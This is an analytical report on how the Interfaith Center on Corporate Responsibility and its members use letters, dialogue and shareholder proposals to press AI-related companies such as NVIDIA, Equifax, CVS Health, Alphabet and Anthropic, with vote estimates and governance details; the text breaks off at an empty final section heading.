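# How the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility Tries to Change AI Companies

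## What ICCR is and how it expects investors to change companies

The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR) is a New York coalition of more than 300 institutional investors that presses large companies to do less harm to people and the environment. Its members own shares in those companies. Many are religious bodies, such as orders of Catholic sisters, Protestant denominations and church pension boards; others are labor unions, foundations and commercial asset managers. Members write to managers, meet them in private and, if that fails, file shareholder proposals, which are usually non-binding requests that shareholders vote on at a company's annual meeting. Members developed this method in the 1970s in response to apartheid in South Africa, and now use it on companies that build or deploy artificial intelligence (AI).

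Together the members manage more than $4 trillion, according to ICCR's *2026 Proxy Resolutions and Voting Guide* (2026). That total includes everything they manage for anyone, and each member decides for itself how to vote. ICCR's own revenue was $3.93 million in 2025, against expenses of $4.04 million, according to its annual report, *Shareholder Action for a Better Future* (2026). Nearly half the revenue came from grants, with the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network among the funders, and $1.15 million came from members' dues. The list of contributors also includes companies that members have challenged, such as Pfizer, Coca-Cola and JPMorgan Chase, but doesn't give amounts. It includes no frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general AI models).

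The Investor Alliance for Human Rights, which ICCR created in 2018 to bring in investors beyond its own membership, does much of the AI work. The Alliance has more than 150 investors in 14 countries, with over $9 trillion in assets. Its staff and members press AI developers to study how their products affect people's rights, with particular attention to surveillance and autonomous weapons. Other ICCR programs deal with AI in health care, digital technology in low-wage work, and data centers.

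### From General Motors to a theory of change

ICCR grew out of a 1971 shareholder proposal at General Motors, in which the Episcopal Church asked the company to withdraw its operations from South Africa until apartheid ended. ICCR's *A Faithful Voice for Justice* calls it the first shareholder proposal from a religious sponsor. Other churches joined the campaign and formed the committee that became ICCR. Tim Smith, who joined the staff in the early 1970s and now advises ICCR on policy, recalls in *Looking Toward the Future* that it started with six Protestant denominations and that Catholic orders followed. The investment firm Calvert became the first secular member in 1982.

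General Motors took fifteen years to leave South Africa. In the summer of 1986 churches and pension systems filed 185 proposals on apartheid, and on October 20 General Motors announced the sale of its South African investments. IBM followed the next day. ICCR counts both as historic victories. Fifty US companies left that year. It is hard to say how much of this the shareholders caused, because by then the campaign against apartheid was a mass movement, and Congress had imposed sanctions over President Reagan's veto earlier that October.

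ICCR now publishes a theory of change, which explains how it expects its work to take effect. ICCR mobilizes investors who share certain values, and they jointly present companies with a moral case and a business case. ICCR expects companies to then adopt and carry out better policies, which reduce risk, give competitors a model to copy, and leave people and the planet better off. Nongovernmental organizations contribute knowledge of how corporate practices work out in practice, and ICCR itself lobbies for supportive rules.

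Mobilizing investors achieves little unless they act together, and a coalition that ranges from the Adrian Dominican Sisters to Schroders Investment Management has no common voting policy. So the theory assumes that investors who share a concern will act on it by signing letters and voting at meetings. It also assumes that managers will have a reason to give way, either because they find the investors' case persuasive or because they want to avoid a public vote.

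A new policy then has to change what employees do, and investors can read a published policy far more easily than they can check whether engineers follow it. The approach also relies on competitors following. In January 2026 the Investor Alliance relaunched talks with 105 companies in sectors with high human rights risks, and chose to concentrate on the top fifth of each sector in the hope that the rest would follow. They might, but a company that turns away a customer on human rights grounds may simply lose the sale to a rival.

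The last step, from corporate practice to people's lives, has the least evidence. Over three years, 21 investors held 24 dialogues with technology and renewable energy companies about business in conflict zones. ICCR reports better due diligence and disclosure as a result, but those are changes inside companies. ICCR members also urge fashion brands to join an injury insurance scheme for garment workers, which by ICCR's account covers four million workers and their families. A brand's decision to join can directly affect an injured worker's income. Few decisions by AI companies have such a direct link to people's lives. A developer's report on its risk procedures is several steps removed from the patient or job applicant whom a model misjudges.

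### From letter to vote

A campaign usually opens with a letter. In the past year, 24 investors approached ten large technology companies about their scores from Ranking Digital Rights, a research project that grades companies on privacy and free expression. This led to nine active dialogues, which are private talks between investors and a company's managers that can go on for years. ICCR's *Catalyzing Corporate Change* (2026) credits dialogue with most of the coalition's progress and describes filing shareholder proposals as a way to escalate when talks stall. Proposals are always filed by ICCR's members, alone or with others, rather than by ICCR itself, and members filed 436 for the 2026 season.

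Filing a proposal has force because Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a company to print qualifying proposals in its proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on. The requirements the SEC adopted in 2020 applied to the 2026 season. A shareholder could file after holding $2,000 worth of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Shareholders could not pool their holdings to reach a threshold. Each could submit one proposal per meeting, of at most 500 words, and had to offer times to discuss it with the company.

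Companies could leave out proposals that failed these tests or fell under one of the rule's exceptions, such as the one for ordinary business matters. For decades, they first asked the SEC's staff whether it would object, which was known as the no-action process. The staff's answers were not legally binding, but companies and investors generally followed them, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (2026). The staff largely suspended the process in November 2025, and in September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the whole rule.

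A shareholder with $2,000 in stock can use a proposal to get the attention, and perhaps the votes, of the large investors in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Before the filings began, companies often ignored such small shareholders. In 1970 a mining executive, whom ICCR does not name, refused to receive an Episcopal bishop and offered to read a memorandum instead. A proposal is harder to ignore because the company has to send it to every shareholder at its own expense, and its directors normally have to state a position on it. In 1983 the SEC commissioner Bevis Longstreth (ICCR's history prints the surname as Longworth) said of the people who run large funds, "The trustees actually have to look at it."

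Filing a proposal also gives the filer something to trade. The company will often ask to negotiate, and if it commits to the main requests, the filer may drop the proposal before the vote. This is called a withdrawal for agreement, and it spares the company a public count. James McRitchie, an individual filer, reports in *Proxy Season* (2026) that 15 of 20 proposals filed directly in 2025 succeeded, mostly through agreements. But McRitchie specializes in corporate governance, where the threat of a vote is more serious. *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), a tally by the law firm Cooley, puts average support in 2026 at 34% for governance proposals and 15% for social ones, which include most human rights requests.

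If the company and the filer don't reach an agreement, the proposal goes to a vote, and the filer campaigns for it by sending memos to other shareholders. ICCR does not expect majorities. *Vote Your Proxies* (2026), published by ICCR, describes double-digit support as very successful because it gets the attention of managers and other investors. The filer can submit the proposal again the next year, within limits. Under the 2020 thresholds, a company could refuse a repeat proposal if its latest support was below 5% after one vote in the previous five years, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more.

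Those thresholds matter a good deal because the method depends on patience. A social proposal that kept getting 15% of the vote, the 2026 average, would clear the first threshold and just meet the second. It would miss the third, so after that vote the company could keep it off the ballot until three calendar years had passed. Before 2020 the thresholds were 3%, 6% and 10%, so investors could have filed the same proposal every year.

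### Church money and human dignity

Religious members' reasons for doing this start with stewardship, the idea that people are morally responsible for how they use the money in their care. Quakers and Methodists in colonial North America refused investments that supported the slave trade, and Islamic law prohibits earning interest. ICCR places itself in this tradition, but its members mostly keep their shares, whereas avoiding a "sin stock" spares the investor complicity without changing the company. They believe that a part-owner shares responsibility for what the company does and therefore has a duty to speak up.

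A coalition that includes rabbis, Franciscans and Danish pension funds also needs a moral vocabulary that does not depend on any one faith, and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights supply it. Under this 2011 standard, companies should find, prevent and remedy harms linked to them, including through their business relationships. The principles are not a treaty, and no court enforces them. They are useful to ICCR because they require a company that cannot address every harm at once to start with those most severe for people, regardless of how much those harms cost the company. Practitioners call these harms salient, to distinguish them from material risks, which are large enough to matter to investors financially.

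In 2026 the coalition gained a new religious text to draw on when Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) on AI and human dignity. The theologian Raúl Zegarra explains that Leo's question is what people decide to do with the technology, and whether the outcome will resemble the Tower of Babel, a work of power and pride, or the promise of a new Jerusalem (Harvard Divinity School, 2026).

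ICCR's chief executive, Josh Zinner, welcomed the encyclical's "moral clarity and analytical rigor" in a statement posted by ICCR, and linked it to income inequality and the concentration of corporate power. In the annual report, he presents it as an inspiration for a communitarian response to AI. ICCR also reposts an *MIT Technology Review* article (May 29, 2026) on how the encyclical could guide individuals. None of this appears to have changed what members ask of companies. ICCR's voting guide already included ten AI proposals that February, so the encyclical lent authority to an existing program.

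### What the NVIDIA proposal leaves out

The proposals themselves contain little of this language. For example, Open MIC, a nonprofit ICCR member that focuses on technology and media companies, filed a proposal for the 2026 annual meeting of NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips. ICCR (2026) lists the proposal under human rights, with tags for AI, conflict zones and military contracts, but the phrase "human rights" does not appear in its text. Open MIC asked NVIDIA to explain the strategic rationale for its military sales, including how they would contribute to long-term shareholder value despite lower margins, heavier administration, and legal and reputational risks.

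In the supporting statement, Open MIC presents war as a source of liability. It points out that companies and executives can be liable under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, for assisting those who commit abuses, and that plaintiffs have sued defense contractors on such grounds. It also quotes NVIDIA's warning to investors that controversy over its products could hurt the brand. In ICCR's annual report, by contrast, Camille Bisconte de Saint Julien of LBP Asset Management, another ICCR member, writes about how military AI affects accountability and human judgment, though the underlying worry is presumably the same.

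Members have several reasons to translate moral concerns into business terms. Many asset managers and pension funds have a legal duty to act in their clients' financial interest, so they can support a request about undisclosed risk more easily than one about the ethics of war. Managers also find it harder to dismiss a question about the business as outside a shareholder's concern. Smith says the aim is to convince companies, and that raising a moral voice in the boardroom is not enough. The business case also keeps the coalition together, because a secular fund can sign without sharing the sisters' theology.

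This proposal did not go to a vote. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network, lists it as omitted in its database entry, *Report on the strategic rationale for engaging in military sales and contracts*, but gives no reason. Four other shareholder proposals reached NVIDIA's ballot, according to Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). One of them, from the ICCR members Green Century and Mercy Investment Services, concerned greenhouse gas emissions from the use of NVIDIA's products and won 18% of the vote, according to Green Century's *Shareholders Call for NVIDIA to Report Carbon Costs of AI* (2026).

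A filer that makes a financial argument can also be rebutted on financial grounds, and Open MIC's case looks weak on those grounds. To show that sales to foreign governments make the share price volatile, it cites a news story about US limits on exporting the H20 chip to China, where the buyers were mainly commercial. Lower margins are a mild threat to a company whose gross margin, by Quartr's figures, was 71.1%. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* notes that critics of shareholder proposals already complain that filers pursue unrelated causes "under the guise of 'risk management.'" Those critics could easily cite this proposal, which ICCR classes as human rights but Open MIC argues for on the basis of profit margins.

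Under the UN Guiding Principles, NVIDIA would have to ask who might die or lose their freedom because of a sale, and what it could do about that. The larger drawback of Open MIC's request is that it did not ask NVIDIA to do this. NVIDIA could have met the request in full with a report showing that military customers pay well and that its lawyers have the liability under control.

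## Agreements reached through dialogue: Equifax and CVS Health

Two other AI proposals from the 2026 season ended in agreements, one at the credit bureau Equifax and one at the health company CVS Health. Open MIC worked on both. It filed the CVS Health proposal, and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, an ICCR member and funder, filed the Equifax one. Both filed in late 2025 and withdrew their proposals after the companies promised to publish more about their use of AI. The companies matter because they apply AI to the credit records and medical data of millions of people, though neither is a frontier AI developer.

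### Equifax: a section instead of a report

Equifax sells consumer data that lenders, employers and landlords use to screen applicants. The foundation's proposal, which ICCR prints in full in its voting guide, asked for a report on how the company manages the risks and opportunities of developing and deploying agentic AI, meaning software agents that act on their own to achieve a goal. Equifax said it had more than two dozen such agents in production.

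The foundation pointed to Equifax's record. A 2017 breach exposed sensitive information about 143 million Americans and cost the company up to $700 million. In 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Equifax had supplied inaccurate credit scores for millions of people over three weeks, and in 2025 a federal regulator fined it $15 million for failing to investigate disputed credit information properly. The foundation did not blame AI agents for any of this, but automating more decisions is worrying at a company that has struggled to correct its mistakes about people.

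Equifax agreed to disclose information on the risks and opportunities of its AI, with what ICCR calls "a focus on governance refinements, risk and value proposition, and human impacts." The agreement is broader than the foundation's resolution in that it covers effects on people, which the resolution did not mention. It is also looser, since it covers AI in general and doesn't commit Equifax to assessing its agents. According to Open MIC's *Cybersecurity and Privacy*, the new disclosures were to appear in upcoming shareholder filings, and Equifax would keep talking to investors in 2026. Equifax also said it would consider disclosing how AI might improve access to credit for people who have traditionally been unable to get it.

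There are signs that Equifax kept its promise. Its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026), published in March, has a section on responsible AI that touches on each of the promised subjects. On governance, Equifax reports that it has integrated its AI governance program into its wider risk management and that its experts review how staff develop, test and introduce models. On value, it reports an improvement of nearly 30% over older models. On human impact, it says with surprising frankness that it expects its agentic AI platform and other tools to "reduce our reliance on manual headcount" over three years.

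Equifax also included the disclosure on credit access, which it had only agreed to consider. The company promotes OneScore, a credit score that also draws on records such as phone and utility payments. It estimates that OneScore could produce scores for 21% more applicants than a traditional score. Used alongside a traditional score, OneScore could let lenders approve 15.5% more applicants without extra risk.

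It is hard to tell how much of this Equifax would have published anyway. The company titled its proxy statement "EFX.AI: Powering the Future," and the figures on credit access advertise a product. On risk, Equifax lists guardrails, checks on data usage and evaluations of fairness but does not include their results with the list, so an applicant who lost an apartment because of a wrong score could not learn from it how often such errors happen.

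### CVS Health: disclosure without the charter

CVS Health, which runs pharmacies and owns the insurer Aetna, reportedly planned to spend $20 billion on technology over ten years, partly on AI "personal health agents" that would analyze patients' lab results, insurance claims and data from wearable devices. Open MIC was concerned about the security of this technology. The board's audit committee oversaw cybersecurity, but its charter did not mention AI, and no director appeared to have credentials in cybersecurity or AI. Open MIC asked the board to add AI-related cybersecurity risk to the charter and to ensure that the committee's members had adequate expertise in either field.

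ICCR says CVS Health agreed to expand its disclosure on AI and to take more steps to help ensure adequate expertise on its board. The agreement, as ICCR describes it, leaves out the charter and no longer requires the expertise to be on the audit committee. Open MIC itself mentions only continued talks and disclosures, which were to cover AI risk and the board's oversight of AI.

CVS Health's board approved a charter for its audit committee on March 18, 2026. The *Audit Committee Charter* (2026) requires the committee to periodically review the cybersecurity aspects of the company's information security program, and requires its members to be financially literate. It does not mention AI or require technical expertise. On the same day, the board elected a new director, John Gallina, a former chief financial officer of the insurer Elevance Health, and put him on the audit committee.

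CVS Health's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), published in April, contains more of the promised disclosure. It confirms that a shareholder withdrew a proposal after "productive discussions," but doesn't name the shareholder or the subject. It also reports that the audit committee regularly reviews security risks related to AI, and that directors attended management presentations on AI during 2025. The committee therefore already does some of what Open MIC wanted in the charter. Adding this work to the charter would make it a standing duty, while describing it in a proxy statement doesn't require the committee to continue it. Open MIC only filed its proposal in late 2025, so the agreement probably doesn't explain that year's presentations.

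The best evidence on expertise is CVS Health's (2026) announcement in August that Teresa Heitsenrether, the chief data and analytics officer of JPMorgan Chase, would join its board on November 18. Chief executive David Joyner cited her knowledge of AI, among other things. The company did not connect the appointment to any shareholder request or say that she would join the audit committee, though Larry Robbins's departure had just left a vacancy there. CVS Health says it wants to become a "health technology company," so it might well have recruited her without a shareholder request, but her background is close to what Open MIC found missing.

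Equifax more or less met its filer's main request. CVS Health's charter amendment was half of what Open MIC asked for, so that outcome is better described as a partial concession than a success. Open MIC may still have been right to settle, because most social proposals lose by a wide margin and CVS Health could have ignored a non-binding vote. In 2026, the company could also have tried to leave the proposal off the ballot.

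### How common agreements are

By ICCR's count, members withdrew 58 of the 436 proposals for the 2026 season, or 13%, because they had reached agreements with the companies. The share was 19% in 2025 (66 of 347) and about 21% in 2024 (84 of nearly 400). Of the other 2026 proposals, 256 went to a vote, companies excluded 97 on their own judgment without an SEC staff view, members withdrew 15 for other reasons, and ten were still awaiting a result.

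That makes the decline look steeper than it was. Governance proposals, on matters such as shareholders' right to call special meetings, made up 255 of the 2026 filings, and one member, Chevedden Corporate Governance, filed most of them. Very few ended in agreements:

| Subject | Proposals filed | Agreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 33 | 13 | 39% |
| Corporate political responsibility | 34 | 13 | 38% |
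| Health | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| Diversity and racial justice | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Climate change | 38 | 9 | 24% |
| Human and worker rights | 43 | 6 | 14% |
| Governance | 255 | 7 | 3% |

Without governance proposals, the rate for 2026 is 51 out of 181, or 28%. The totals for 2024 and 2025 include governance proposals, so this doesn't show that members did better than before. Governance also distorts the voting figures, since ICCR attributes the rise in average support from 20.2% to 27.4% mainly to higher votes on governance. The number of agreements is a safer guide, and it fell from 84 in 2024 to 66 in 2025 and 58 in 2026. Unilateral exclusion probably contributed, since a company that can omit a proposal has less reason to bargain. But the larger drop came between 2024 and 2025, before the SEC's staff stepped back.

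Human and worker rights, the category that covers most AI proposals, had the lowest agreement rate outside governance. That rate depends partly on how ICCR sorts its cases, since it listed the CVS Health proposal under human rights in February but the agreement under governance in the summer. Counting that agreement under human rights would raise the category's rate to 16%, which is still the lowest.

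The AI agreements also look modest beside others from the same season. After two years of talks with Green Century, Bank of America agreed to stop lending to companies that drive deforestation. Two grocery chains, Albertsons and Sprouts, agreed to require their avocado suppliers to be certified as free of recent deforestation. These commitments change whom a company does business with. In the human rights category, the manufacturer Eaton came closest to this kind of commitment when it agreed to address monitoring of the end use of its defense systems in its human rights policy. The food service company Aramark made roughly the same kind of agreement as Equifax and CVS Health. The Sisters of St. Francis of Philadelphia asked its board for a pay philosophy that ensures a living wage, and Aramark agreed to publish more about what it pays hourly workers.

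### Dialogue without a filing

Much of ICCR's work on technology never involves a proposal, so it doesn't show up in these totals. The Ranking Digital Rights campaign's ten approaches to companies led to nine active dialogues, which is a good response rate, but it only shows that companies were willing to talk. Ranking Digital Rights publishes its scores, so anyone can check later whether a company has improved on something the investors raised, though the scores won't show why it improved.

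ICCR reports more results from the three-year project on conflict zones: better procedures for when a conflict breaks out or escalates, safeguards attached to sales in high-risk places, and better analysis of conflict risk. Safeguards on sales would change what companies do, which is important when their AI can end up in military hands. However, ICCR does not name any company that made these changes. The results are ICCR's own account, and both of its partners in the project have ties to it. The Heartland Initiative is an ICCR member, and the PeaceNexus Foundation is one of ICCR's funders.

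### What research on engagement has found

Fabrizio Ferraro of IESE Business School and Daniel Beunza, then at the London School of Economics, spent four years studying ICCR's records, interviewed both investors and companies, and watched some of the meetings between them, according to PRI's 2014 summary of their work. They then picked six companies that ICCR had engaged for ten years or more. They judged that investors were instrumental in bringing about change at Wal-Mart, Merck and Ford, but ineffective at ExxonMobil, Dillard's and Tyson. Ferraro and Beunza chose these cases to build a theory, and few engagements last that long, so the even split doesn't show how often ICCR's engagements succeed.

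Members filed a proposal on equal employment opportunity at Wal-Mart in 1998. The company challenged it at the SEC, and the first meeting was contentious. Private talks followed, and in 2006 Wal-Mart published its first report on the gender and ethnicity of its employees. Members withdrew a proposal that year and publicly praised the company. By then, eight years of work had produced the report and what the researchers considered modest changes. The talks slowed from 2007, after management changed and the investors lost a key ally.

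Merck went further. Members wrote to its board in 2001 about access to HIV drugs in poorer countries and filed a proposal in 2003, after which the company agreed to talk. In 2010 Merck adopted a new strategy on access to medicine, which it had developed itself with feedback from ICCR's members. Ferraro and Beunza attribute this partly to the members' habit of discussing general ideas instead of insisting on particular policies. This somewhat supports Open MIC's decision to accept a loose commitment and continued talks from CVS Health, provided the talks go on long enough.

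Dialogue seemed to work by giving arguments to people inside a company who already had doubts. It failed at ExxonMobil, where there was no room for internal disagreement about climate change. Ferraro and Beunza's *Creating Common Ground* (2018) compares ICCR's climate dialogues with Ford and with General Motors. According to IESE, the dialogue with General Motors failed because ICCR members did not win enough trust from senior managers, who rejected the idea of "climate risk" and maintained that global warming was "a public policy issue." An AI company could easily say the same about surveillance or autonomous weapons.

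*Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, examined a larger sample of 2,152 engagements by one large asset manager with US companies between 1999 and 2009, and found that only 18% succeeded. These were not ICCR's engagements, and the data came from the manager's own records, but the result suggests that even a big shareholder usually fails to get what it asks for.

Success is hard to define in all such studies. *The Contingent Role of Conflict*, by Beccarini, Beunza and colleagues, divides engagement into establishing a dialogue, developing a solution and implementing it. The nine Ranking Digital Rights dialogues have completed only the first step. Equifax and CVS Health have agreed on solutions and partly carried them out, but the solutions consist mostly of disclosure. The timescale is also awkward for AI, because Wal-Mart took eight years to publish a report,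 and an AI company would replace its models many times in that period.

### Private talks and public evidence

Outsiders can partly check the results of the private talks with Equifax and CVS Health, because the companies' promises concerned public documents, and anyone can compare a proposal with a charter or a proxy statement. But they can't see the wording of the agreements. ICCR and Open MIC summarize the CVS Health agreement differently, and without the text it is impossible to say whether the company has done everything it promised investors. Filers could easily solve this by publishing the letters in which companies set out their commitments.

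Investors may be moving toward less publicity. ICCR's news page features an article headlined "It doesn't need to be in the press," about investors giving companies more flexibility in how they communicate their sustainability efforts. A company that fears political attack may well agree to more if it can do so quietly, but then the only people who can confirm the result are those who take credit for it.

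A harder objection to answer is that disclosure is not the same as changed conduct. Disclosure can lead to change when it includes figures that outsiders can track, as with Wal-Mart's breakdown of its workforce. The figures Equifax has given so far are about AI's benefits. It could also publish how often consumers dispute results that AI helped to produce, and how often those consumers turn out to be right.

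At CVS Health the gap is wider. In July 2026 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to Joyner about denials of care in Medicare Advantage, the form of Medicare that private insurers run. The subcommittee had conducted an earlier investigation after reports that insurers were using AI to limit patients' access to care after a hospital stay. The senators complained that weak reporting requirements let insurers hide the full extent of denials. CVS Health reports that Aetna approves more than 95% of eligible requests for prior authorization within 24 hours. Open MIC's proposal was about protecting patients' data from attackers, and the agreement, as ICCR and Open MIC describe it, does not specifically commit CVS Health to disclose whether AI plays a part in denying patients care.

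## Alphabet and the limits of shareholder pressure on frontier AI developers

Equifax and CVS Health negotiated with the shareholders who had filed proposals. Alphabet, Google's parent and a frontier AI developer, instead let its shareholders vote, with little risk of losing because its founders control most of the votes. The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian ICCR member, led an AI proposal at Alphabet that won 14.29% of the vote in 2025 and another that won 3.73% in 2026.

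### From advertising to the audit committee

In 2025 SHARE asked Alphabet to publish an independent human rights impact assessment of its AI-driven targeted advertising. Such an assessment studies how a product or policy affects people's rights. The proposal, which appears in PRI's *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI Driven Advertising Practices*, notes that advertising brought in more than 75% of Alphabet's 2023 revenue and that algorithms deciding who sees an ad can discriminate. It also cites a precedent from 2019, when Google published a summary of an outside assessment of a tool for recognizing celebrities' faces. SHARE campaigned for the proposal in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2025), a memo to other shareholders.

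That October, Alphabet's board rewrote its committees' charters and deleted a reference to civil and human rights that had been in the audit committee's charter since 2020. SHARE responded with a proposal on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan, asking the board to give the audit committee formal oversight of how Alphabet develops and deploys AI, including risks to the human rights of users and others. The asset manager Parnassus Investments and the Danish fund PFA Pension joined the filing, according to SHARE (2026).

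The board replied in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) that all the directors already oversee AI and that three committees share the detailed work. A new Risk and Compliance Committee covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including AI "as needed," while the audit committee covers finance and infrastructure and the compensation committee covers AI talent. The board argued that broad charters let the committees stay "nimble and flexible."

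SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) answered that Alphabet had first explained this arrangement only because a shareholder proposal prompted it to. It added that splitting the job three ways without naming AI in any charter would make it harder to hold anyone accountable. SHARE's best example was Google's decision in 2025 to drop its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Shareholders could not tell whether the board had known about the change.

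*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the results, credits SHARE's proposal with moving Alphabet to create the new committee. The dates don't fit, because the proposal objects to charter changes made in October 2025, the same month the board set up the committee. SHARE more convincingly attributes the committee to a legal settlement. Shareholders had sued the directors on the company's behalf over alleged antitrust violations, and Alphabet settled by committing $500 million over ten years and reorganizing its compliance oversight. ICCR's members can't easily use the courts to change the board's structure as these shareholders did, because a lawsuit requires a breach of legal duty and no court enforces the UN Guiding Principles. The same reorganization removed the human rights language that SHARE wanted restored.

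### Taking out the founders' votes

Alphabet has dual-class shares. Each Class A share has one vote and each Class B share has ten. (Class C shares have none.) By Alphabet's count, there were 5,823,665,113 Class A shares and 835,779,041 Class B shares on the record date for the 2026 meeting, so Class B carried 8,357,790,410 votes, or 58.9% of the total. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares, which gives them 27.4% and 25.3% of all votes, respectively.

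The official result therefore can't show how other investors voted, and Alphabet doesn't publish results by class. But their support can be estimated by assuming that every Class B vote was cast against the proposal. If F is the number of votes for, A the number against and B the number of Class B votes, support among everyone else is F / (F + A − B). *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* takes its totals from Alphabet's Form 8-K, which lists about 461 million votes for SHARE's proposal and 11,863 million against.

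461 / (461 + 11,863 − 8,358) = 461 / 3,966 = 11.6%

Alphabet counts abstentions as votes against, which lowers the estimate to 11.5%. The true figure is even lower if some Class B holders supported the proposal or didn't vote, so 11.6% is close to the maximum.

Page and Brin made the proposal's defeat certain, but nearly nine in ten outside votes also went against it, and it would have failed under one vote per share. By contrast, nearly all outside votes must have gone to a proposal to introduce one vote per share, from the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management and the ICCR member Mercy Investment Services. That proposal won 31.1% of the vote, and outside investors cast only about 32% of the votes at the meeting.

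The same calculation changes how the other proposals look. Vancity Investment Management filed one on AI-generated misinformation, and Zevin Asset Management (2026) urged shareholders to support another on the handling of customer and user data. A conservative group filed the proposal on the data used to train AI.

| Proposal at Alphabet, 2026 | Official support | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|
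| One vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Customer and user data | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| AI in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |

SHARE's 2025 proposal did far better with outside investors. The one-vote-per-share proposal won 30.6% that year, which its filers calculated was 98% of outside votes, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. By the same ratio, SHARE's 14.29% would be roughly 46% of outside votes. SHARE's outside support apparently fell from almost half to about an eighth in a single year, with the same founders in control.

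The charter amendment probably got little support because it told directors how to organize their work, whereas an impact assessment would have given investors information. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on voting, concludes that investors are reluctant to override a board unless the filer identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. It also suggests that some worry about overloading audit committees. Many investors do like the general idea. In a Glass Lewis survey that SHARE cites, almost half of US respondents wanted AI oversight written into a charter or similar document. But SHARE's resolution named the audit committee just after Alphabet had moved much of that committee's risk work elsewhere. By April, SHARE was arguing in its memo for AI oversight in the charters of the "relevant" committees, which was a better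 request, but shareholders had to vote on the original one. The vote also fell short of the 5% the proposal needed to return the next year.

### Amazon, Meta and the average vote

AI proposals also get low support at other companies. The proxy adviser ISS counted 18 AI proposals filed by the end of June 2026, 13 of which reached a ballot, according to Mishra's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*. Average support was 7.8%, down from 10.4% a year earlier, although support for environmental and social proposals, excluding anti-ESG ones, rose slightly to 15.2%.

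Most of these votes take place at a few technology companies, and dual-class shares at some of them lower the average support for AI proposals. Founders control 60.8% of the votes at Meta, according to Glass Lewis. At Amazon, which has no such shares, 18.4% of votes supported a request to report how AI and data centers affect the company's climate targets. Similar proposals won 7.4% at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta. Excluding Class B shares, support at Alphabet was about 23%, so its outside investors were probably at least as sympathetic as Amazon's.

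Investors can still reject an AI proposal without founders' votes. At Amazon, a proposal for a council to advise on AI from the workers' point of view won 0.001% of the vote. Proposals at Meta and Alphabet on the data behind their AI products won more support, which barely changed at either company between 2025 and 2026. At Meta, it rose from 9.9% to 10.2%.

Amazon also shows how a company can avoid votes by excluding proposals. It tried to exclude twelve in 2025. The SEC's staff agreed on five, filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026, after the staff had stopped reviewing most exclusion requests, Amazon gave notice that it would exclude seven, and none of them went to a vote. Alphabet excluded far fewer, perhaps because its founders' votes already protect it.

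### What investors can do at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

Until recently, ICCR's members could not use shareholder proposals at the three best-known AI startups because none was publicly traded. Anthropic filed its S-1 registration statement on October 26, 2026, and announced the filing that day (Anthropic, 2026). It completed its initial public offering on November 20 at $83 a share, according to its notice of the closing (Anthropic, 2026).

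Buyers of Anthropic's public shares got very little voting power. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock. The public can buy Class A, which has one vote per share. A single Class F share, owned by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. According to the S-1, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The exception is when most of the co-founders can't agree, in which case their share's votes are divided in the same proportion as the public's.

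Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, is a separate check on the board. It elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes can decide the other three. The trustees appoint their own successors, so shareholders have no say in who serves. The current four are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Even so, ICCR's members might do better to seek a meeting with the trustees than to file a proposal that the founders can vote down.

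Under the SEC's 2020 requirements, an investor who bought $25,000 of stock in the offering could not submit a shareholder proposal until November 2027, and one who bought $2,000 would have to wait until November 2029. AI could change considerably by then, and the SEC may have rescinded Rule 14a-8.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic describes its purpose as securing the benefits of AI and mitigating its risks. A shareholder filing a proposal could cite this purpose to the board, but doing so wouldn't give the shareholder any more votes.

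Members have less leverage over OpenAI. While it stays private, they can write to it and ask for meetings, but they can't threaten a shareholder vote. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted an S-1 and that a listing might "be a while." In August, Wiredesk's *Anthropic files confidential S-1 for IPO, plans super-voting shares to shield founders* (2026) reported that OpenAI had postponed the listing until 2027.

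Investors can influence xAI only through its parent, SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). A new shareholder with $25,000 of SpaceX stock could file a proposal from June 2027. It would go to investors who bought into a rocket company as well as an AI developer.

### Pressure through the backers

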